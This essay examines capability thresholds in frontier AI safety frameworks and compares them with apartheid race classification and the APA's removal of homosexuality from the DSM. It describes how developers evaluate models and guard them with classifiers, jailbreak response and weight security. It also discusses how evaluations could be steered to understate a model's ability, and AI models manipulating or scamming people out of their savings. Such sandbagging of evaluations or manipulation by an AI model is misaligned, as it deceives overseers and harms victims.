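# Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies: who draws the lines, who judges the hard cases, and how the lines move

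## What is a capability threshold, and what follows when a model crosses one?

A capability threshold is a written description of something dangerous that an AI model might be able to do, such as helping a person with little training to make a biological weapon. Companies that develop the most advanced models publish lists of these thresholds and promise certain precautions for any model that reaches one. The precautions can include guarding the model more heavily against theft, restricting which questions it will answer and for whom, and sometimes not releasing it or even stopping its training.

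Such a document is generally called a safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, had published one by the time of METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

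### The working parts

A threat model describes who could cause what harm with an AI model, and by what steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An attacker must complete every stage to succeed, so the abilities that matter are those that would help a person through a stage where they would otherwise get stuck. Help with a laboratory procedure that keeps going wrong may therefore matter more than reciting textbook facts.

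The company uses the threat model to set the capability threshold, the level of ability at which it thinks severe harm becomes meaningfully more likely. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The comparison point is called the baseline, and what the model adds to a person's chances beyond it is called uplift.

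An evaluation tests whether a model has a particular ability. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached the threshold. If the results leave doubt, it can order "deep dives": attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous behaviour, assessments by outside organisations, and studies in a working laboratory. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best supporting software available, because they want to know what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

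The class describes the model with its protections off, so a model in a high class may still be fairly safe in the form customers use. It may, for example, decline every dangerous request.

Someone has to decide formally whether a model has crossed the threshold, because test scores alone do not settle it. OpenAI describes this decision, called a determination, as "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That evidence includes how good the tests themselves were.

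Once OpenAI determines that a model has crossed a threshold, it applies safeguards. Some guard against misuse (training the model to refuse, filters, bans on abusive accounts), some against theft of the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), and some against harmful behaviour by the model itself. For each plausible route to harm, OpenAI commits to choosing a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a level of performance it has to reach. The framework therefore keeps a finished model off the market only if the company judges both that the model has crossed the threshold and that the safeguards aren't good enough.

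### Where the design came from

Anthropic released the first version of its RSP in September 2023, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The policy put a simple conditional into practice: if a model can do X, the company does Y. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about the company's legal duties, OpenAI credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's 2023 policy set out levels of capability and the measures needed at each level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic called these sets of measures AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the measures in place before a model reached the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such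 frameworks.

A commitment of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y" lets a company commit itself before anyone knows when the danger will arrive. People who disagree about whether models will be able to do X in two years or in twenty can still agree on what should happen if they do. But the commitment is firm only if people can recognise when a model can do X, and if Y is definite.

### One threshold from end to end

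Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective from 8 July 2026, contains a table of thresholds. The first, "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", covers the threat that people with an ordinary technical education, alone or in groups, could use a model to make or obtain a known type of weapon and then use that weapon. A separate threshold for novel weapons covers the threat that a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

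A model reaches the non-novel threshold if it can "significantly help" individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them, where the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic technical background. That includes people with very different skills. A microbiology graduate has handled cultures and a mathematics graduate probably has not, so the same model could help one of them a great deal and leave the other stuck. Anthropic does not quantify "significantly" or state a baseline for this threshold. For novel weapons, the baseline is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

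Anthropic names no test in its policy for whether a model has crossed a threshold, writing that it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide this. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, with the evaluations it ran, their results and any other evidence it weighed. If it releases a markedly more capable model between reports, it must provide a separate analysis of that model. OpenAI's biological evaluations are an example of such tests. They measure how well a model supplies sensitive information at each of the five stages, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, and whether it can operate relevant tools directly, for example by ordering precursor materials over the internet.

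Anthropic's own specialists carry out the assessment and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the same risks anyway. Crossing the non-novel weapons threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to bring in an outside reviewer, but the trust may ask for one.

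As for what follows, Anthropic undertakes to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, a wording which assumes that they are already running. They consist of classifiers (separate AI models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers), access controls, continual attempts to break the defences, and a set of security measures. Anthropic had sketched in October 2024, while still building them, how the protections against misuse would fit together:

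- The company vets some customers, looking at how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their work is, and adjusts the safeguards for those who pass. A biologist with a legitimate need can in this way get answers that the ordinary user cannot.
- Classifiers check requests and answers in real time. The one that reads answers updates its score while Claude is still writing, so that it can step in partway through.
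- Slower monitoring goes over the exchanges again. A cheap model might scan them all and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- When somebody finds a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its restrictions, a rapid-response procedure patches the hole and retrains the classifiers.

For security, the plans included requiring several people to authorise any access to the model's weights and planting decoys, such as fake weight files, to expose intruders.

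Anthropic continues to test these safeguards. In October 2026 it announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met a goal, set in February, of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. It had compared an automated system with the bug bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

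The RSP's table has one column for Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and another for recommendations to the whole industry. In the non-novel weapons row, the recommendations call for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using the company's products or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. In terms of the simple conditional of 2023, the X in this row is a phrase that two executives interpret, and the Y is fairly concrete about the means but less so about the results.

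### The three current frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind arrange the same parts differently. The latest known text of OpenAI's framework is version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI was still applying its wording on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model called Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. By November, it required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

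The latest version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It added a lower class of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, beneath the existing Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, explains that a Tracked level triggers assessment and mitigation, in proportion to the risk, once a risk becomes significant. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Before release, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' terms. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of version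 3.0, lists the risk domains.

The table uses "misaligned" for a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known version, December 2026 | RSP 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Risk domains | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
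| Names of the classes | No ladder of classes, one threshold per row; "ASL" now refers to sets of safeguards | High; Critical | Tracked Capability Level; Critical Capability Level |
| Who makes the determination | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision | An internal governance body approves the safety case |
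| What each class requires | Non-novel weapons: ASL-3 protections. Novel weapons: the same over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers. Misaligned AI: published account of capabilities, monitoring and risk. Automated research: logging of all critical AI development, research into much stronger security, outside review of Risk Reports | High: security controls, and in most cases sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: sufficient safeguards during development too, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what they are | Tracked: proportionate assessment and mitigation. Critical: the strictest governance and mitigation, with an approved safety case before broad release |

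All three companies decide internally whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has the most elaborate procedure, in which an advisory group reviews a report on each model's capabilities and recommends what to do. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and may decide without waiting for them.

### Five decisions

Anyone who sets up a classification of this kind has to settle five things, whether or not they do so openly.

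1. Which dangers get a category. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have one for cyberattacks and Anthropic's table has none, while only Google DeepMind lists manipulation. A danger without a category has no threshold for a model to cross, so the framework attaches no safeguards to it, however serious it may be.

2. Where the line falls. Had Anthropic written "doctorate" in place of "undergraduate degree", a model would have counted as over the line once it could help people with doctorates, who need less help to begin with. A few words can move a model from one side to the other, and its users with it.

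3. How to judge a doubtful case. Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies. At OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group rules on whether the framework covers a model at all when that is unclear.

4. What membership requires. The burden varies a good deal even within one framework. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs only stronger security at OpenAI, whereas one that reaches High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can have it.

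5. Who may change the rules. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI the advisory group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. It is not a power that sits idle: Anthropic brought five successive versions of the RSP into force between February and July 2026, and in that time it reworded the threshold for novel weapons once and the one for automated research twice.

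## Why would anyone call a risk category a form of power?

How a few specialists at Anthropic word a definition may affect whether Claude answers a biologist's question, and may slightly raise or lower the risk to the public. This is definitional power, the ability to determine what others must do by deciding what belongs in a category. People tend to overlook it because whoever holds it seems only to be describing something.

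In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that classification works this way. They worked across sociology and information science, and they began with dull material, such as lists of causes of death, to show that politics is present even there.

Bowker and Star describe a classification as a set of boxes into which people put things so that they can then do some kind of work. Ideally, the boxes would follow one consistent principle, never overlap, and cover everything. Bowker and Star found no working system that managed all three, and doubted that one could exist. People therefore have to compromise, and the result depends on who took part and what they needed. The original International Classification of Diseases, which doctors use to record illness and death, had some 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets of the time. Outsiders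 saw only the forms and codebook of one health insurer's claims system, but doctors had wanted very fine codes so that they could bill for each procedure separately, while clerks and hospital administrators had wanted broad ones that were quick to enter.

Once the system is running, clerks learn the codes, programmers build them into software, and after some years hardly anybody remembers these quarrels or that the categories could have been different. Bowker and Star call this naturalisation. The categories still distribute benefits and burdens, but people who fit them comfortably barely notice them, while people who don't fit have to adjust.

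Designers of a classification usually add residual categories, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", for whatever fits nowhere else. The designers of the disease list spread these categories throughout it so that uncertain cases would not pile up under any one illness. A person who does not fit may experience what Bowker and Star call torque, in which an official category pulls against the person's history, family or home and twists their life. Their first example is tuberculosis patients, whose plans had to wait on a sanatorium's tests.

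### Race classification in South Africa

The Union of South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950) required the Director of Census to enter everyone in a national register as white, coloured or "native", the state's word for black Africans. Other apartheid laws used these classifications to control where people could live, work and go to school, and whom they could marry. Parliament repealed the Act in 1991, according to *Population Registration Act, No. 30*, an encyclopedia's introduction to extracts from it.

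A white person was someone who "in appearance obviously is, or who is generally accepted as" white, unless they were generally accepted as coloured. A native was someone who belonged to an African "race or tribe", or was generally accepted as belonging to one. Anyone who fit neither definition was coloured. About a million people fell into this category, and most of the borderline cases arose there.

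The South African lawmakers knew that they were not measuring a biological fact. Some members of parliament wanted a test of descent, or "blood", but *What's in a name*, by the sociologist Deborah Posel, shows that the Minister of the Interior insisted on social standing, as the community judged it. Speakers in the debates repeatedly pointed out that few white South Africans could rule out mixed ancestry, so a strict rule of descent would have threatened the lawmakers' own place in the register.

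The 1951 census takers did much of the first round of classifying. According to Posel, they were typically unemployed and poorly educated, and the government gave the jobs to loyal white supporters. Each classifier could use whatever signs of race he or she trusted. Officials put pencils into people's hair to see whether they stayed, felt their earlobes, and asked what they ate and whether they slept in a bed. One claimed to know a coloured man by the way he spat. When a man came before a Cape Town appeal board in a waiter's uniform, the board counted the uniform as evidence because it considered waiting coloured work.

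Posel argues that this looseness made the law more effective, since it gave legal force to whatever officials already believed. Bowker and Star distinguish between sorting things by a fixed definition and sorting them by how closely they resemble a typical example. Apartheid officials could do either, and when a person's papers did not match their appearance, the official chose which counted.

The Union of South Africa let anyone object to a racial classification, whether their own or somebody else's. Anyone objecting to another person's classification had to deposit ten pounds, which the state kept if the objection failed. Objections had no time limit until parliament set one of 30 days in 1956, according to the encyclopedia article *Population Registration Act, 1950*. The minister appointed a board of at least three people, chaired by a serving or former judge or magistrate, to hear the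 case. The person whose race was in question could appeal the board's decision to the Supreme Court.

An appeal took fourteen months on average, and going to court was expensive, but the courts upheld the board in only one of ten reported cases about the merits of a reclassification. Those ten were not a fair sample, since they came from people with the money and evidence to persist, but they suggest that judges outside the registration system could read the same words very differently. Bowker and Star say about 100,000 people sought reclassification, most of them without success, whereas Posel describes appeals as remarkably rare. According to figures for 1968, officials made 265 changes. The people concerned had requested all 227 of the moves into a more privileged class, but only four of the 38 moves down.

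Reclassification could split a household. In one family, officials classified one twin as coloured and the other as African. Sandra Laing grew up with white parents, and was ten when her white boarding school expelled her because of her brown skin. The state reclassified her as coloured, which meant she could legally live with her family only as a registered servant. Her parents fought the decision as far as the Supreme Court. After two years the state reclassified her as white, but parents at white schools still did not want her there. As an adult she lived with a black man and applied for another reclassification to make the relationship legal. In Cape Town, another family's daughter studied by correspondence for eight years while the family contested its classification, because enrolling at a coloured school would have counted as evidence that she was coloured.

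David Wong came from China and lived in a white part of Durban. His neighbours swore affidavits that they accepted him as white, and since general acceptance was a legal test, he received a white identity card. In 1962 a member of parliament angrily protested that anyone could see Wong was Chinese, and parliament amended the Act so that the board would classify people by the descent they claimed. Lawmakers had declined to make descent the test when it endangered white families, but they adopted it after the acceptance test admitted someone they wanted to exclude.

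### Where the comparison with AI models stops

The South African state classified people, whereas AI developers classify their own products. Nobody loses a home or a school because Google DeepMind places a model at a Critical Capability Level, and nothing in the governance of AI models so far resembles the cruelty of the pass laws.

The incentives also differ. A South African applicant had to persuade an official who gained nothing by agreeing. A developer judges its own case, so it is more likely to be too lenient than too strict. The people who would suffer most from a lenient mistake, such as the victims of a biological attack, have no part in the decision and no board to appeal to.

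Better instruments would not have helped the classifiers in Pretoria, because there was no underlying property for them to measure. In the case of AI there is one, and an experiment can test whether a model can help a graduate past a laboratory step that keeps failing. The South African case is still relevant to AI in a narrower way, because loose criteria give discretion to whoever applies them, and those who write a definition may change it when it starts to work against them.

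### Do models change because of the thresholds?

People, unlike chemical elements, react to how they are classified. In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) describes a looping effect, in which a classification changes the people it covers and experts then have to change the classification to keep up. One of his examples is multiple personality, a psychiatric diagnosis that spread after a few sensational cases around 1970. At first, patients showed the two or three personalities that their therapists expected. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities became part of the diagnosis.

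A name does not do this alone. Hacking lists five elements that act on one another: the classification, the people in it, the institutions that deal with them, what everyone believes about them, and the experts. Posel applies his idea to apartheid, where the register shaped so much of daily life that people came to experience themselves in its terms. Applicants told the boards about their hair, their diet and their standard of living because officials looked for these things. Some coloured families in Cape Town spent years building a record of acceptance as white by switching from Afrikaans to English, taking jobs with employers who were not strict about identity cards, and attending white churches.

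Hacking was writing about people, but *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann 2020) notes that philosophers have also discussed this kind of feedback in other things. In Bowker and Star's example, once a film is rated X, its director has a strong incentive to make it really X-rated. The rating can therefore change the film, even though only the director is aware of it.

The staff of an AI company are in the director's position, because they know where the threshold lies while they are building the model. They can leave dangerous material out of its training, which makes it less useful to an attacker, and anyone who wants the policy to work should welcome that. They could also keep the score down without reducing the model's ability, by choosing tests it is likely to fail or by making little effort to draw out what it can do. The model would then score below the threshold even though its ability was above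 it. OpenAI guards against this by testing versions that almost never refuse, although outsiders have to take it on trust how hard the testers tried. Showing that a company had steered its tests would take records of how it designed them before and after it saw the first results.

Changes in the models can also move the line. OpenAI fixed its baseline for novices at the tools of 2021. Had it written "currently available tools", each release would have raised the baseline for the next one, and models could have become much more dangerous without any one of them adding much to what was already available. Naming a year prevents this, but a company can still rewrite the threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's two rewordings of its automated-research threshold in 2026 fit Hacking's pattern, but we can't tell from the sequence alone why the company made them, since people also rewrite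 definitions that turn out to be bad.

### The case for treating a threshold as a measurement

A safety engineer might object that a model that can guide a graduate through making a pathogen is dangerous whatever anybody calls it. On this view, a threshold is an attempt to detect that danger, and if it does so badly, the remedy is a better test, which sociology will not supply.

Hacking's own work partly supports the engineer. Body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. It is a continuous scale, so somebody had to choose the cutoffs, and the World Health Organization did so only in 1998, at 25 for overweight and 30 for obesity. Hacking wrote in 2006 that being obese makes an important difference to life expectancy but being overweight does not. A doctor worried about early death therefore learns more from the cutoff at 30 than from the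 one at 25, even though a patient at 29.9 hardly differs from one at 30.1. Hacking also insists that his account of moving targets does not make the research any less objective.

Lines are also unavoidable. Bowker and Star say every category favours some point of view, which they consider inescapable and not bad in itself. A developer with no threshold would still have to decide whether to release each model, and would have to argue each decision from scratch, perhaps with a launch date already set. Bowker and Star also observe that the people with the most power get the loosest classification of their work, because they can set their own terms. By that reasoning, a company that publishes a definite threshold gives up some power that it would keep with a vague policy or none.

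Another objection to Bowker and Star concerns their claim that all category systems are moral and political. If that is true, a critic could make the same charge against any threshold, wherever it was set, without showing whether this one was set carefully or cynically.

The engineer is right that the danger is real and that evidence can show one line to be worse than another, but evidence seldom narrows the choice to a single line. No experiment will show whether a "basic technical background" ought to mean an undergraduate degree or a technician's diploma, or how much help is "significant". The answer depends on how much risk people are willing to accept and what they would give up to reduce it, and at present each company decides for everyone. Answering the charge that "political" fits every category equally well requires saying when the word applies more and when it applies less.

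### A test for definitional power

A classification is political to the extent that there are several defensible places to draw the line, some parties gain or lose depending on where it is drawn, and one of those parties draws it.

The body mass index meets the three conditions only in part. Other cut-offs were possible, and a lower one means more customers for the makers of weight-loss drugs, but the World Health Organization doesn't sell those drugs. South Africa's definition of a white person met all three conditions about as fully as any definition could. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons also meets them, though with far less at stake for any individual. Reasonable people could have worded it more strictly or more loosely. Stricter wording would protect the public by bringing models under safeguards sooner, but it would also cost the company money and frustrate some legitimate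 users. Anthropic chooses the wording itself, so it has a more direct stake in the outcome than a credit rating agency paid by the borrower. The same wording from an independent body would make the threshold less political, but no more accurate.

Where these conditions hold, the idea of definitional power predicts that deciders will resolve doubtful cases in their own favor more often than the evidence warrants. It also predicts that lines will move when they start to work against the interests of the people who draw them, as South Africa's did after the Wong case. A decision made under these conditions can still be right.

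It is not always obvious which outcome the person deciding a case will prefer. Some white schools in Cape Town took in children whom the local school board's minutes described as "slightly coloured". The national rule was rigid, but principals applied it according to their needs. They had to protect the school's white status and also fill its classrooms, so they admitted many of these children and turned others away with the excuse that the school was full.

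An AI developer usually benefits from finding that a model falls below a threshold, since this spares the company new safeguards or a delay. When the safeguards are already running, as Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are, placing another model above the same line adds little burden and may earn the company some credit for caution. Such a finding is therefore weak evidence against definitional power. The evidence would be much stronger if a company ruled that its model had crossed the threshold in a case that could have gone either way, and then held back a profitable release or stopped training. It would also count against definitional power if outside experts who saw the same evidence and had nothing to gain regularly reached the same determinations as the company.

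A company that learns more about a danger should redraw its lines, so a change of wording proves little on its own. The measurement view explains revisions better if they tighten requirements about as often as they loosen them and follow new findings about the danger. Definitional power explains them better if they mostly loosen requirements and come when a model is about to cross a threshold. Bowker and Star themselves warn that there is "no simple prediction" from a set of interests to the classification that results, so a single case settles little. The comparison has to rest on a series of decisions, considering what the company knew at each one and what it stood to lose by deciding the other way.

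## Who decides which dangers get a category?

When a company lists the dangers of AI, it first has to settle which categories should exist. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) faced the same question over homosexuality. The APA publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the list of conditions that psychiatrists in the United States recognise as illnesses. The first edition, in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, listed it as a "sexual deviation". The APA removed it in 1973, amid argument over whether the category should exist.

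### How the APA removed a diagnosis

Gay people said the label helped others deny them housing, jobs, custody of their children and entry to the country, TIME reported in 1974. Activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, the psychiatrist Jack Drescher recounts in *Out of DSM* (2015), and the association responded by putting some of them on panels. One was Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the federal government had fired after learning he was gay. At the 1972 meeting the psychiatrist John Fryer joined him, wearing a rubber Halloween mask and using the name "Dr. H. Anonymous". Fryer had already lost a trainee post at the University of Pennsylvania for being gay, according to Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* (2019).

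Much of the activists' evidence was old. Alfred Kinsey's surveys of the 1940s and 1950s had found homosexual behaviour to be far more common than psychiatrists believed, although a common condition can still be an illness. A 1957 study by the psychologist Evelyn Hooker addressed the question more directly. She gave psychological tests to 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and experts who did not know which men were gay found no difference between the groups. Psychiatrists had based their view largely on people who came to them for treatment. Drescher writes that the profession mostly ignored the research until activists pressed it on the APA.

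Hooker's results could not settle whether homosexuality was a mental disorder until someone defined the term. Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist on the American Psychiatric Association's nomenclature committee, proposed a definition in a June 1973 paper, part of the association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973). A disorder had to either regularly cause distress or regularly be associated with some general impairment in functioning. Many gay people were content and functioned well, so homosexuality in itself did not qualify. Some colleagues considered it a disorder simply because they thought heterosexuality was the best way to function. Spitzer replied that by that standard the diagnostic manual would also have to list celibacy, racism and vegetarianism.

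Spitzer was not impartial. According to Zachar and Kendler (2012), who compare the APA's decision with the astronomers' vote on Pluto in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*, he had attended a secret meeting of gay psychiatrists and come away wanting to help them. His definition also excluded homosexuality and little or nothing else. He went through the manual and found that every other disorder met it, except perhaps mild forms of a few other sexual deviations, such as voyeurism, which the APA kept in the manual.

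Drescher says that the nomenclature committee agreed with Spitzer and that several other bodies then accepted its work, but Zachar and Kendler say that Spitzer expected the committee to refuse and bypassed it by collecting support from three other committees. The proposal reached the board of trustees on 15 December 1973. Thirteen trustees voted for it, none voted against, two abstained and four were absent.

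Psychoanalysts who objected collected 234 signatures and forced a referendum, the first on a board decision in the APA's 129 years. In April 1974 the APA announced that members had upheld the board by 5,854 votes to 3,810, with 367 abstentions. The majority is usually given as 58 per cent, which counts the abstentions, but it was 61 per cent of the members who took a side. If the electorate was 17,910, as Kihss (1974) reported in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, turnout was about 56 per cent, not the quarter that opponents later complained of.

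They had a better complaint about the campaign. All three candidates for APA president and two vice-presidents had signed a letter to members urging them to support the board. The letter did not mention that the National Gay Task Force had suggested it and raised $3,000 to print and post it. Judd Marmor, one of the signatories, conceded afterwards that it would have been "more correct" to mention this.

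The APA kept part of the diagnosis under the same code number, as "sexual orientation disturbance", for people whose attraction to their own sex distressed them or who wanted to change it. Spitzer called this a compromise in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981). According to Drescher, it still gave therapists grounds for trying to make gay patients heterosexual, and presumably for billing insurers. The next edition renamed the diagnosis, and the APA dropped it only in 1987, after critics had asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were also mentally ill.

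Many psychiatrists had not changed their minds. Four years after the referendum, a medical journal sent questionnaires to 10,000 APA members, and 69 per cent of the first 2,500 to reply thought homosexuality was usually a "pathological adaptation", according to TIME's *Sexes*. These early respondents may not have been typical. But Spitzer's definition was designed to let people accept the removal without agreeing that homosexuality was as good as heterosexuality, and some evidently did.

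The APA could have acted in the 1950s if the evidence had been enough by itself. Protest got psychiatrists to look at the evidence, and Spitzer's definition gave them a way to base a decision on it. That history doesn't make the decision wrong, and Zachar and Kendler think homosexuality should never have been in the manual. Pressure would count against a decision if it took the place of evidence, but here the evidence had been in print for sixteen years.

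Zachar and Kendler argue that when the evidence doesn't settle a question and the decision can't wait, informed experts should make it after consulting widely, under a procedure that the wider profession accepts as fair. Choosing those experts is awkward because they can have a stake in the outcome. Many of the specialists in homosexuality, for example, would lose their speciality without the diagnosis. AI has a similar problem, because the people who know most about what a new model can do usually work for the company that is about to sell it.

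### Who writes the list at an AI company?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat model for each danger. OpenAI decides which dangers to track using its own research and, "where appropriate", the views of academics, independent specialists, industry bodies, and the US government and its partners. It names one industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI itself. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) likewise describes developers discussing extreme risks with academia, government and industry.

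Neither the company nor the Forum mentions consumer groups, trade unions or election officials, although some of the independent specialists may share their concerns. The Forum accepts that developers cannot decide alone how much risk AI's benefits justify. It says this decision needs "inclusive public discourse" and invites comments on its report by email.

The APA's dissenters needed only a couple of hundred signatures to force a vote. An OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the framework or object to how colleagues carry it out, but that doesn't help much if they think the list itself is wrong. Gay psychiatrists also knew that the manual harmed them, and how. Someone whom a chatbot will talk out of their savings in 2028 can't protest about it in 2026, because they don't yet know it will happen to them.

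### Why the lists look alike

METR compared the policies of twelve developers in December 2025. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, at least ten covered cyberattacks, and six covered automated AI research, in which models do the work of AI researchers and so speed up the development of more capable models. Only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA covered manipulation. Unlike the others, Cohere, a Canadian developer, included child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

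The Forum gives four tests for whether a danger belongs in a safety framework:

- AI must add to the risk, and not merely replace a tool that works about as well, such as a search engine.
- The harm must be severe and large in scale. The Forum suggests serious harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There must be a credible path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
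- The harm must come too fast to stop or be hard to reverse.

A biological weapon passes all four tests. An epidemic could kill a great many people, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is released, so it makes sense to act before the first attack. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice fails most of the tests, and its maker can correct it after the first complaints.

OpenAI had published five criteria two months earlier. They nearly match the Forum's but add that the danger must be measurable. OpenAI says it took them partly from Meta's framework, and Meta also belongs to the Forum. A company that cites an industry consensus may therefore be citing something it helped to write. The Forum gave its members' existing choices a common rationale, which later developers can adopt without working out their own. It probably didn't create the convergence, because its members had all published frameworks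 before its report appeared.

Agreement from someone who sells no models would be better evidence that the companies' list of dangers is right. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. This gives the companies' choices some support, though lawmakers had drawn on the companies' frameworks. The inclusion of manipulation is harder to explain as copying, because most companies had left it out.

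Automated research is the least obvious category on the usual list, because speeding up research doesn't directly injure anybody. OpenAI includes it, arguing that progress could outpace the people who are supposed to find and control new dangers. Meta doesn't give it a category but considers it when assessing what a model could do in biology or cybersecurity. Both approaches are defensible, but a company that gives automated research its own category has accepted that a danger can qualify through its indirect effects, which matters for what OpenAI did with persuasion.

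### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A model would have reached the Critical level if its writing could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks do not fit its criteria. It did not say which criteria they fail.

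According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would replace the persuasion category with its Model Spec (a document about how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations that detect and disrupt influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules, and no longer as a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that even when a problem needs a response from society, the company still has to do its part.

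Persuasion is most likely to fail the severity criterion. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A manipulated election may cause neither, at least not in a way anyone could trace. California's law on frontier AI sets a lower bar of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A company that chooses the higher bar excludes many dangers before anyone looks at the evidence on them.

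Financial fraud is another route to severe harm. Meta's framework puts automated long-running scams under cybersecurity, although much of the skill involved is persuasion. In these scams, a model wins a victim's trust over weeks and then takes their savings. The losses could in principle add up to an enormous sum, but they would come from a great many small thefts, which a test designed for sudden disasters tends to miss.

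*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is harder to dismiss than a shift on a questionnaire because it shows what people did with their money.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more covert kind of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

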